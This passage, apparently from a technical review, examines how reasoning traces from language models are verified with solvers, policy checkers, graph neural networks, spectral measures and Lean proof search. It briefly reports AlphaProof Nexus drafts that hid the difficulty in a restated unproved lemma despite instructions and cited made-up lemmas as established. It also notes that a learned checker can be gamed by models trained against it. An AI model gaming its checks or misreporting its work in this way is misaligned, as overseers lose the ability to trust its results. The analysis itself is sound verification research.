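Another problem is that GPT-5 writes the program from the question, so the program may not match the prose reasoning. Perrier compared the two for certified runs. In 43% of these runs, every operation in the program matched a line of the prose, but in 19%, fewer than half did. For those runs, a certificate gives little information about the reasoning a user would read.

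### Asking whether a step follows

A type checker can establish that an operation received suitable inputs, and a solver can go further and establish that a conclusion follows from stated premises. In VeriCoT, Feng and colleagues use a language model to translate each reasoning step into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is". To test whether a step follows, a solver called Z3 searches for a situation in which everything accepted so far is true and the step is false. If none exists, the step follows. If the step and everything accepted so far cannot all be true together, the step is a contradiction.

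When a step is neither, as many are, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense. Z3 then checks the step again, using only the proposed premises that are consistent with what it already has. A step that still does not follow counts as *ungrounded*. If the model cannot express a step in the available logic after several attempts, the step counts as *untranslatable*.

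In one example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" does not follow from his birth year alone, because no formula yet connects birth years with ages. It follows once the model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The step "Charlie is at most 15" would be ungrounded unless the model found another premise to support it. Feng and colleagues write that this step would contradict the age premise, but a 14-year-old is both at most 15 and at most 18. People can easily misjudge what follows from formulas, even exact ones.

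A solver of this kind could miss all three faults in the notebook trace. It tests whether a result follows from the premises, and the formula doesn't record how a step reached that result. Step 2 adds dollars to pens, but its bill of 13 dollars does follow, because the question gives the price of a pen. Step 4 is a defense of a figure that Z3 has already derived, so it could pass too. Step 3 needs a premise about sales tax, and whether it passes depends on whether the language model that judges premises accepts that one.

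Feng and colleagues measured VeriCoT against final answers on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The two right-hand columns below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Problems | Right before checking | Traces accepted | Right among accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 56% | 11% |
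| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 26% | 21% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 17% | 10% |

The check is clearly informative on the logic puzzles, whose text already consists of short facts and rules. On the biomedical questions, it accepts traces with wrong answers almost as often as traces with right ones, so passing the check is only weak evidence that an answer is right. These figures do not measure the quality of the reasoning, since a trace that has a bad step but a right answer counts as right. The check was probably correct to reject some of the traces with right answers.

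The most common reason for failure was an ungrounded step, but a poor translation can also cause a rejection. A newer checker, *SymDiag* (2026), is meant to distinguish the two. Before it calls a solver, it checks the structure of the formulas, including whether each predicate has the right number and type of arguments.

### A commercial policy checker

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. Language models first turn the policy into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When an answer arrives, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the meanings of the translations, and by default the service proceeds only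 if all three agree. The solver then returns one of four main verdicts:

- Impossible, if the premises contradict the policy
- Invalid, if the policy and the premises rule the conclusion out
- Valid, if they imply the conclusion
- Satisfiable, if they leave it open

In one example, a park charges 37.50 dollars in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether that is enough. The chatbot says no, but it is enough if the senior buys credits. Without credits, the price is 22.50 plus 10, or 32.50 dollars, and tax brings it to 35.75. Each credit costs 60 cents and covers one dollar of the fee, but using credits caps the discount at 25%, which raises the fee to 38.125 dollars before tax, including processing. Fifteen credits cost 9 dollars and leave 23.125 to pay in cash, so the total with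 tax is about 35.34. The solver found this combination and returned Satisfiable, while two Claude models that served as judges approved the chatbot's answer.

Even here, the verdict depends on how the policy is read. If the tax applied to the whole fee of 38.125 dollars instead of the money spent, the route with credits would cost about 35.94 dollars, and "no" would be correct. A mistranslation can also leave the verdict unchanged. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a faulty formula and a correct one lead to the same verdict, no score based on the verdict alone can tell them apart.

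An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, 377 valid and 186 invalid, and ran each pair three times. They used policy rules that no person had corrected.

| Checker | Wrongly accepted (of 558) | Correctly accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all agreeing | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 5.6% |
| One translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% |
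| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 7.6% |

The service wrongly accepts a third as many answers as the judges do, but it also accepts fewer than half as many valid ones. The share of its accepted answers that are invalid is only two percentage points lower than the judges' share. The ten errors may come from as few as four pairs, because each pair appears three times.

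An and colleagues report these results as 99.4% "soundness", by which they mean one minus the share of false acceptances among all 1,689 decisions. Unlike soundness in logic, this is a measured rate, and it depends on the mix of valid and invalid answers. If the checker accepted the same share of invalid answers in a batch with no valid ones, the figure would be 98.2%. The researchers argue that an operator with thousands of daily conversations needs to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. That is a fair reason to report the number, but a checker that never accepted anything would score 100%, so they also report recall.

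### What the rules cost

People have to write the rules, or at least correct them. An and colleagues spent several person-hours on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy denies a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both passages into unconditional rules, so the solver returned Impossible for a passenger who had been refused boarding. The policy was also unclear about whether a passenger who travelled after a five-hour delay could claim a refund, and the researchers thought only someone who knew the subject could settle that.

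After the corrections, the service accepted 20 of the 44 valid statements, up from 11, and none of the 18 statements that were not valid, down from two. Only about a third of the test statements had been kept out of the correction process. Eighteen cases are also too few to establish a low error rate, since a checker that wrongly accepts 15% of such statements would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 18. The work is worthwhile when many conversations concern the same policy, but larger documents need far more of it, and one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

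Reasoning about arbitrary questions rarely allows that kind of reuse. Types for dollars and counts do not help with a legal argument, and VeriCoT accepted only 15% of the traces on tax law even though it could generate its own vocabulary and premises. Perrier puts the share of correct answers with a complete typed proof at 40 to 60% on school arithmetic. More rules would cover more traces, but each new rule can conflict with an exception elsewhere, as the airline's boarding rule did.

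Finally, people set the thresholds by hand. Perrier tunes them to balance keeping enough runs against filtering out badly typed ones. Type theory does not imply that 80% of operations should have valid units, and the obvious logical requirement would be all of them. Amazon's default of three matching translations is a similar choice. When An and colleagues accepted agreement between two of the three, correct acceptances rose from 169 to 191 and false ones from 10 to 14. An operator can choose between those settings by weighing how much each kind of error matters, but the counts come from one test set, and the solver's proofs do not cover the rate of false acceptances on the next policy.

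## Training a graph property on examples

A model trained on labelled graphs may catch faults that no hand-written rule covers. Most researchers use a graph neural network (GNN) for this, although some reduce each graph to a few summary numbers and give those to a simpler classifier.

### From a graph to a score

A GNN starts with a set of numbers for each step, called the step's *features*. These may describe the step's position in the trace, how many arrows enter and leave it, or what its text means. To represent the meaning, a separate model converts the step's text into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for sentences with similar content.

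The next stage is *message passing*. In each round, every node combines its own numbers with those of the nodes that have arrows into it. Suppose each step of the notebook trace has a single feature, its number of incoming arrows, and the GNN updates it like this:

new value = 0.5 × own value + 0.5 × sum of the values of the steps with arrows into it

| Step | Arrows from | Starting value | Calculation | New value |
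|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.5 × 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0.5 × 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 1) | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1 |

Steps 2, 5 and 6 all start at 1, but step 5 ends the round with the highest value of the three because it relies on step 4, which has three incoming arrows. A second round would add information from steps two arrows away.

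*Pooling* then combines the nodes into one summary of the graph. Here the average of the six new values is 6/6 = 1. A classifier turns this summary into a score between 0 and 1. It might compute z = 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 and apply the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker would reject the trace. To score single steps, a GNN skips the pooling and applies the classifier to each node.

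The weights in this example are invented. Real training starts from random weights, then repeatedly scores the labelled graphs and adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. A real GNN has thousands of weights, and people usually can't read a rule off them, although researchers have designed some GNNs to make that possible. Many GNNs also use *attention*, which lets some incoming arrows count for more than others.

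A GNN does not replace an exact rule such as "no cycles". For example, a GNN that uses only arrow counts as features, runs two rounds and then takes an average gives a single chain of 15 steps the same score as a chain of 5 steps beside a separate ring of 10. Each node receives information from at most two arrows back, and within that distance the two graphs contain the same collection of neighbourhoods. More rounds or other features would separate this pair, but the deletion procedure works on every finite graph.

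### What the label measures

Most of these studies label a trace by its final answer, because an answer key or software tests can supply that label without anyone reading the reasoning. The notebook trace reaches the right answer, so its score of 0.27 is a mistake under this label, and training would adjust the weights to raise it. If the label were instead whether every step is valid, 0.27 would be a good score for the same trace.

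A model trained on whether final answers are correct estimates how often traces with similar graphs end in a correct answer. This can help a developer choose among several attempts, but it is only indirect evidence that the steps follow from one another. Labels for individual steps address that question more directly. They are expensive, so researchers often get them from another language model, whose mistakes then become part of the criterion the model learns.

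The studies also measure success in different ways. Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the mix of right and wrong cases, while *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. The curve plots the share of wrong steps a checker flags against the share of correct steps it flags, as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two wrong steps score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply these figures by 100.

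### Graphs drawn from the text

An early system, Lang Cao's GraphReason (2023), merged several solutions to one question into a single graph and used a GNN to help choose the answer. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each trace as a tree. Its program, LCoT2Tree, has a language model summarise the trace as a numbered sketch, then splits the trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and matches each piece to the sketch. It attaches a piece that moves forward in the sketch to the previous piece, and starts a new branch when a piece returns to an earlier point. Labels on the links show whether a piece continues, explores, backtracks or verifies.

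For each language model and benchmark, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 traces with right answers and 1,000 with wrong ones, so guessing would be correct half the time. They compared their GNN with a classifier that received only the length of the trace, because wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. On average, the GNN was 5.63 percentage points more accurate. Its advantage was 7 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, but less than 2 points on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, where the length classifier was already 76 to 85% accurate.

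In a tree, each node has only one parent, so step 4 of the notebook trace could not have arrows from all of steps 2, 3 and 5. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction with a system called CoT2Graph. The system splits a trace at transition words, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, compares each step with every later one. Llama labels the relation as inference, background, observation, reflection, repetition or none, and rates its strength from 0 to 10. On a trace of average length, about 62 steps, this took more than two minutes on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

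CoT2Graph then merges steps that repeat each other, which can create cycles even though every original arrow runs forward. A cycle usually means that the model returned to an earlier result, perhaps to check it, so a "no cycles" rule would reject traces because the model double-checked its work.

The GNN receives the arrows, their labels and strengths, and six numbers describing each node's position and arrow counts, but not the text. It predicts whether GPT-5 Mini, given the answer key, judged the final answer correct. The traces are responses to graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

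| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

CoT2Graph is ahead in every row, but not by much. For the first row, Banfi and colleagues repeated the test on 11 random splits of 545 traces, and accuracy typically varied by two or three points between splits, about as much as the gap between CoT2Graph and LCoT2Tree. The shares of right and wrong answers also differed between models, which makes accuracy harder to interpret. When Banfi and colleagues scored the two kinds of answer separately with F1 and averaged the results, CoT2Graph got 51.5 on the MiMo traces, compared with the 50 or slightly less that coin tosses would get.

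CoT2Graph's separate GNN for single steps recognised 66.5% of the redundant steps and 65.2% of the relevant ones, where guessing would get about half. It recognised only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had labelled as hallucinated, meaning factually wrong or unsupported. Banfi and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on how a step relates to its neighbours, while hallucination depends on the content of the step itself. This is plausible, but the 7.9% is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A model can score this low by labelling nearly every step as correct, as often happens when errors are rare, even if the graph contains some information about them. An AUROC would have shown whether the graph contains such information.

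### Two results on structure alone

*LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for structure. Its system draws arrows with a small entailment classifier instead of a language model, and normally gives the GNN an embedding of each step's text. One experiment replaced the embeddings with structural features, such as the number of parents and children and the step's place in the trace. The ranges below cover traces from three language models.

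| Problems | Text embeddings | Structural features only |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 70–77% | 45–52% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 77–80% | 48–57% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85–89% | 66–70% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 65–72% | 41–50% |

Right and wrong answers were equally common, so without the text the GNN performed close to chance on everything except programming. CoT2Graph's GNN never receives the text but still beats the length baseline on GPQA.

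The main reason is probably that CoT2Graph's arrows contain information from the text. Llama labels each arrow after reading the problem and both steps, and the label "inference" means it judged that one step follows directly from another. The GNN therefore receives much of Llama's reading of the text, even though its only input is the graph's structure. Jaulmes and Alam's arrows record only entailment or contradiction. When Banfi and colleagues kept every CoT2Graph arrow but replaced the labels with a constant, accuracy on the DeepSeek 7B traces fell from 70.5% to 66.1%, almost exactly the accuracy achieved with length alone. Hiding only the "inference" label reduced accuracy to 63.0%.

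Their method also gives each new step at most three entailment arrows and two contradiction arrows, so a step that draws on ten earlier ones looks much like a step that draws on three. CoT2Graph has no such limit, and its accuracy fell by about four points without the arrow counts. Banfi and colleagues also used a program that estimates which nodes matter most to a GNN's prediction. These were mostly early planning steps in traces with right answers, but in traces with wrong answers they were more often steps in the middle with many incoming arrows, where the language model was combining several lines of reasoning.

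The near-chance results may also reflect the limits of Jaulmes and Alam's model more than the limits of structure in general. In Jiang and colleagues' data, length alone predicted 74 to 76% of outcomes on MATH for two of the same language models. A structural model that predicts only about half of them correctly is not using even the size of the graph.

The scores with text embeddings also call for caution. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so a set of 2,000 traces must contain several answers to many of them. If answers to the same question appeared in both the training and test data, the GNN could recognise the question from its wording and predict the outcome from how often the training traces got it right. Jaulmes and Alam's figures for LCoT2Tree match those that Jiang and colleagues had already published, so the GNN and LCoT2Tree were probably tested on different traces, which makes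 them harder to compare.

### Graphs of the computation

A graph can also show what happens inside a language model as it writes a step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) and studies it on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's layers pass along thousands of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. CRV replaces part of each layer with a *transcoder*, a component trained to produce nearly the same output with only 128 of 131,072 possible features active at a time. With so few active, each feature is more likely to stand for something recognisable, such as multiplication.

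They then draw an *attribution graph* at the last token (a word or part of one) of each reasoning step. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Each arrow's weight is how much one node contributed to another, and the program traces the arrows backwards from the output. Nobody has to decide which steps rely on which. However, the graph describes a modified copy of the model, and it shows how the model computed a step rather than how the argument's steps depend on each other.

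CRV prunes the graph to its most influential parts and computes summary numbers, including the count of active features, their strength, the probability of the most likely next token, and the density of the arrows. A classifier made of many small decision trees, rather than a GNN, turns these numbers into an error score.

Each label in this study applies to a single step. For generated arithmetic and Boolean (true/false) expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a program and a larger language model agreed on it. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they used the language model's labels and reviewed some by hand. The last column below shows the share of correct steps that CRV flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

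| Steps from | Wrong steps | Best other method, AUROC | CRV, AUROC | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 | 79.6% |

With an AUROC of 70.2 on GSM8K, CRV has to flag most correct steps to catch nearly all the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 steps, about 66 are wrong. To catch 63 of them, CRV also flags about 744 of the 934 correct steps. Only 7.8% of the 807 flagged steps are wrong, barely more than the 6.6% in the whole batch. Of the 193 steps that pass, about three (1.6%) are wrong. But a correct six-step solution would almost never pass as a whole. If its steps were flagged independently, its chance of passing would be about one in 14,000.

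For 1,000 arithmetic steps, the same calculation gives about 377 flagged steps, of which 11 are wrong and 366 are correct. Errors are more common among the flagged steps than among all steps, where 12 in 1,000 are wrong, but 97% of the flags are still false alarms.

The data are also cleaner than what a deployed checker would process. Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first error in a trace, because people disagreed about how to judge a sound calculation based on a wrong number. In use, the location of the first error isn't known in advance, so the checker would have to score those later steps too.

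CRV also transfers poorly between kinds of problem. Each row of the next table shows one classifier's AUROC on the three test sets.

| Trained on | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

A classifier trained on Boolean logic does worse than guessing on GSM8K, so a pattern that indicates an error in one domain can indicate a correct step in another. Training on all three sets mostly fixes this for those three, but gives no reason to expect good results on a fourth. On arithmetic, the arrangement of the arrows matters less than the strength and influence of individual nodes. Removing the features that describe the arrangement lowers the AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the node features lowers it to 88.3.

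Access to the model's computation allows an experiment that can't be done with its text alone. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, skipping the second addition. CRV flagged that step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the flag to an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they reran the model with that feature set to zero, it computed 14 + 7 = 21 and then the correct result, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

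These interventions are good evidence that the chosen features contributed to the two errors. They do not show that the patterns CRV relies on usually cause mistakes, or how often a similar edit would make a correct step wrong. Zhao and colleagues present them as a proof of concept and consider CRV too computationally demanding for routine checking.

### Spectral and topological measures

Some researchers summarise a graph by its *eigenvalues*, numbers calculated from a matrix that describes its links. The usual matrix is the *graph Laplacian*. It has each node's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for every linked pair, and 0 elsewhere. For four nodes in a chain, A–B–C–D, it is:

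| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

We can see what its eigenvalues measure by giving the nodes any four numbers a, b, c and d and adding up the squared differences across the links: (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − d)². If all four numbers are equal, the sum is 0, which is always the smallest eigenvalue. The second-smallest eigenvalue, also called the *Fiedler value*, is the smallest possible sum when the four numbers must add up to 0 and their squares must add up to 1. Some nodes must then be positive and others negative, so the sum is small only if few or weak links join the two groups.

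For the chain, the second eigenvalue is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Removing the link between B and C splits the graph into two pieces and lowers the second eigenvalue to 0, because the numbers ½, ½, −½ and −½ then give a sum of 0. Adding a link between A and D to the intact chain turns it into a square and raises the value to 2. Links can also have weights. If the middle link of the chain has a weight of 0.1, the value is about 0.10, close to that of the broken chain.

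Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, applies such measures to the attention inside language models. As a model processes a proof, it assigns weights from each token to the tokens before it, and these weights form a graph. Noël makes the links undirected, which loses the difference between a premise and a conclusion. He then calculates several measures for each layer, including the Fiedler value and the high-frequency energy ratio, which rises when strongly linked tokens have very different internal representations. A threshold on a single measure in a single layer separates valid proofs from invalid ones. Choosing the measure, the layer and the threshold still requires labelled proofs, although Noël describes the method as training-free.

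The test used seven language models and 454 proofs written in Lean. Accuracy ranged from 85.9 to 95.6% when Noël made those choices on the same proofs used for testing. It fell to between 82.8 and 85.9% under cross-validation, which uses separate proofs for choosing and testing, and to between 73.6 and 83.5% on a single held-out fifth of the proofs. Always answering "invalid" would have been right about 57% of the time.

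Even the lower figures may be too high. People wrote all 154 of the original valid proofs and language models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so a measure that detected authorship would have done very well. Noël ran two controls for this and reports the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. In the main comparison, d was between 2.09 and 3.30. When Noël compared 40 human proofs with versions damaged by deleting steps or inserting wrong lemmas, d was 1.10. Among 32 proofs written by models, half of them logically sound, the Fiedler value gave a d of 1.30, but the other measures showed no significant difference. The method therefore probably detects something about validity, but authorship probably accounts for much of the original effect.

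The labels are another reason for doubt. When the method accepted a proof that Lean had rejected, Noël re-examined it and often found that Lean had failed for a technical reason, such as a time limit. Noël relabelled between 33 and 51 proofs per model as valid. Correcting labels mainly where they disagree with a method almost inevitably improves the method's measured accuracy. The corrected totals suggest that Noël counted all of these proofs as valid, although an audit of 51 found that about seven were incomplete.

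The signal is much weaker on ordinary written mathematics. For 227 solutions to MATH problems, d was 0.78 and accuracy was 77.1%, while always giving the more common verdict would have scored 76.6%. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, accuracy was 68.4%.

Attention weights are available only to someone who can run the model. *Sparse Spectral Signatures of Reasoning* describes a version that needs only the text. It links two sentences when their embeddings are similar enough, then computes spectral measures from the graph's Laplacian. On 2,400 traces from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4, the measures showed a statistically significant separation between right and wrong reasoning in 9 of 12 combinations of model and domain. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12, so the signal is almost certainly real, but with a best AUROC of 0.77 it is too weak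 to decide individual cases. A link also means only that two sentences are about similar things, so two sentences about pens may be linked even though neither relies on the other.

*Topological* measures count the separate pieces and loops of a graph. The number of independent loops equals links minus nodes plus pieces, so the chain has 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and the square has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. Persistent homology repeats the count while gradually lowering the similarity required for a link, and records how long each piece or loop lasts. The direction of the arrows doesn't affect the count, so two steps that use the same premise and support the same conclusion form a loop even though the argument is not circular.

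### Length, subject and author

A structural score may predict right answers without measuring the quality of the reasoning. Length is the most obvious alternative explanation, and most of these studies compare against it. The question's subject is another, and it is harder to rule out. LCoT2Tree's trees predict whether a trace answers a MATH or a GPQA question with 83.5% accuracy, while length does no better than guessing. If a model is weak at chemistry and its chemistry traces have a typical shape, a GNN can predict many of its failures by recognising that shape. This may partly explain why LCoT2Tree gains most on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

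The trees also distinguish traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from those by Grok-3-mini with 93.2% accuracy, so a classifier trained on several models' traces could learn which model is more often right. CoT2Graph gives some evidence against this explanation. On the DeepSeek 7B model's traces, a GNN trained on MiMo's traces did almost as well (F1 score of 60.7) as one trained on the DeepSeek model's own (62.0). A GNN trained on the DeepSeek model's traces scored only 50.0 on MiMo's, but those were hard to classify even for a GNN trained on them.

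A better test is to have one model answer the same question several times and use the score to choose an attempt, so that every candidate has the same subject and comes from the same model. Banfi and colleagues did this with five attempts at each of 600 MMLU-Pro questions. The average attempt was right 43.2% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the attempts chosen by CoT2Graph and about 51.6% for those chosen by the best method without a graph. If these percentages come only from the 30% of questions kept out of training, CoT2Graph's lead over that method is about five questions.

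Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with ten attempts at each programming problem. The attempt LCoT2Tree chose was correct more often than the shortest attempt, by 4.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Their percentages would fit test sets of only 65 and 57 problems, which would make the gain three problems for each of the two models. So structure probably carries some information beyond length, subject and author, but the evidence is weak. None of these tests shows whether the score would stay informative if developers trained a language model to raise it.

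Even with more data, a score based only on the arrangement of steps and arrows would miss some errors. Suppose step 5 of the notebook trace said that 20 dollars minus 13 dollars is 6 dollars. The arrangement would be the same, so the score would be too, whereas a program that checks arithmetic would find the error. CoT2Graph might detect it if Llama labelled an arrow differently, but that would depend on Llama's reading of the text.

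The unsupported claim about tax is no easier. Steps 1 and 3 each have no incoming arrows and one outgoing arrow, and both had a value of 0 after the round of message passing. Further rounds wouldn't change these values, because neither step receives any messages. The graph shows that neither step has support from earlier steps, but a reader needs the text to see that step 1 relies on prices given in the problem and step 3 on something the problem never mentions.

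## Combining rules and learned scores without losing the guarantee

A checker can combine a hand-written rule with a learned score. Whether the combination keeps the rule's soundness depends on which one can cause an acceptance, not on the score's accuracy.

### Four arrangements

Let S be the set of traces that meet a specification, R the set the rule accepts, and L the set the learned score accepts. The rule is sound if R lies inside S and complete if S lies inside R.

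In *proposing*, a learned model writes candidates and the rule accepts or rejects each one. Every accepted candidate is in R and therefore in S, so a weak model may waste time or find nothing, but it cannot cause a false acceptance.

*Joint approval* requires a trace to pass both the rule and the score. The accepted set is the overlap of R and L, which lies inside R and so inside S. Completeness is lost because a good trace that passes the rule may fail the score. The layered checks that Bąba and Chudziak propose work this way as long as the later layers can only add rejections.

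In *rescue*, the learned score can overturn the rule's rejections. The accepted set is everything in R or L, so it lies inside S only if L does, and nobody has proved that for an ordinary learned score. Rescue does preserve completeness, since it never rejects a trace that the rule accepts.

With *ordering*, the score only determines which traces the rule examines first. If the rule examines every trace, the accepted set is exactly R. If time runs out first, the accepted set is a subset of R. This proof assumes that the system rejects unexamined traces. A system that accepts them by default is using rescue.

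### A thousand traces

Suppose 600 of 1,000 traces are correct, and a rule accepts 86% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. The rule accepts 516 traces and rejects 484, of which 84 are correct. A learned checker is then applied to the rejected traces and accepts half of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Later, the checker's false acceptance rate rises to 50%, perhaps because the traces now come from a model trained against it.

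To calculate joint approval, we still need the share of the 516 that the learned score also accepts, which is three quarters according to the table.

| Arrangement | Correct accepted (of 600) | Wrong accepted (of 400) | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 516 | 0 | 0% |
| Rescue, score accepts 5% of wrong traces | 558 | 20 | 3.5% |
| Rescue, score accepts 50% of wrong traces | 558 | 200 | 26.4% |
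| Joint approval, 5% | 387 | 0 | 0% |
| Joint approval, 50% | 387 | 0 | 0% |

A 5% error rate matters here because it applies to 400 wrong traces, while there are only 84 correct ones to rescue. Of the 62 traces rescued at first, 42 are correct and 20 are wrong. Rescuing them is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does less than about twice as much harm as a false rejection. After the change, a false acceptance would have to do less than about a fifth as much harm as a false rejection.

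In this example, joint approval loses 129 good traces and catches no additional wrong ones, because the rule had already rejected every wrong trace. Joint approval is useful when the rule's specification doesn't cover everything the user cares about, which is the case for most rules for reasoning. For example, the unit and cycle rules cannot catch the unsupported claim about tax in the notebook trace.

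Suppose the rule accepts 40 of the 400 traces that a careful reader would call wrong. Under joint approval, a score that accepts 5% of wrong traces cuts the 40 to 2, and one that accepts 50% cuts them to 20. No score can raise the number above 40. Under rescue, all 40 stay and the score adds 5% or 50% of the other 360, for a total of 58 or 220.

### Learned proof search

Proposing is most useful when an exact checker can decide nearly everything that matters, and formal proof comes closest to that. A proof in Lean starts with the theorem as a *goal*. The author applies *tactics*, commands that close a goal or replace it with simpler ones. For example, one tactic that swaps the sides of an equation is enough to prove b = a from the assumption a = b. Lean then translates the tactics into a full proof term, which the kernel checks, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning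 and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains. We don't need to trust the tactics, because the kernel should reject the term that a faulty one would produce.

Many tactics may apply to any given goal, but most don't lead to a proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the earliest automated systems for Lean used a learned model to suggest tactics and a search procedure to try them, backtracking after failures. The model improved through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards successful outputs and training makes similar outputs more likely.

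Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known product of this approach. A language model produced AlphaProof's training problems by translating about a million exercises from ordinary language into Lean (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal (Nature Asia, 2025). *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that have since solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

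*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that attempts unsolved problems. The system receives a Lean file containing a theorem, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts this placeholder temporarily. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, edits the marked parts of the file. After each turn, Lean compiles the draft, and any error message goes into the model's next prompt. A run succeeds only when no placeholder is left and a final program has confirmed that the proof compiles and that the model has not tampered with the theorem.

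The full version of the system also ranks unfinished drafts. Lean gives little help with this because it only passes or fails a proof. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The system uses these ratings to choose which drafts to develop further, but a draft must still pass Lean to count as a proof, however high its rating.

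The full version solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, at a few hundred dollars for each success, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A basic version, without the ratings or help from AlphaProof, later solved the same 9. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The learned additions changed the cost of a proof but did not affect whether it was valid. These costs exclude the 344 Erdős problems that were not solved.

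A rating should not decide whether a proof is accepted, because a highly rated draft can fail to prove its theorem. When Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated drafts from a sample of unsolved problems, many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that was the theorem slightly reworded. The model kept doing this even when instructed not to. Other drafts relied on lemmas that the model had made up but described as established results.

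*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) points out that any tactic Lean accepts without an error is a verified step, even if the proof is never finished. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus could therefore skip the parts of a draft that Lean had already checked and concentrate on the remaining gaps.

### The trusted core

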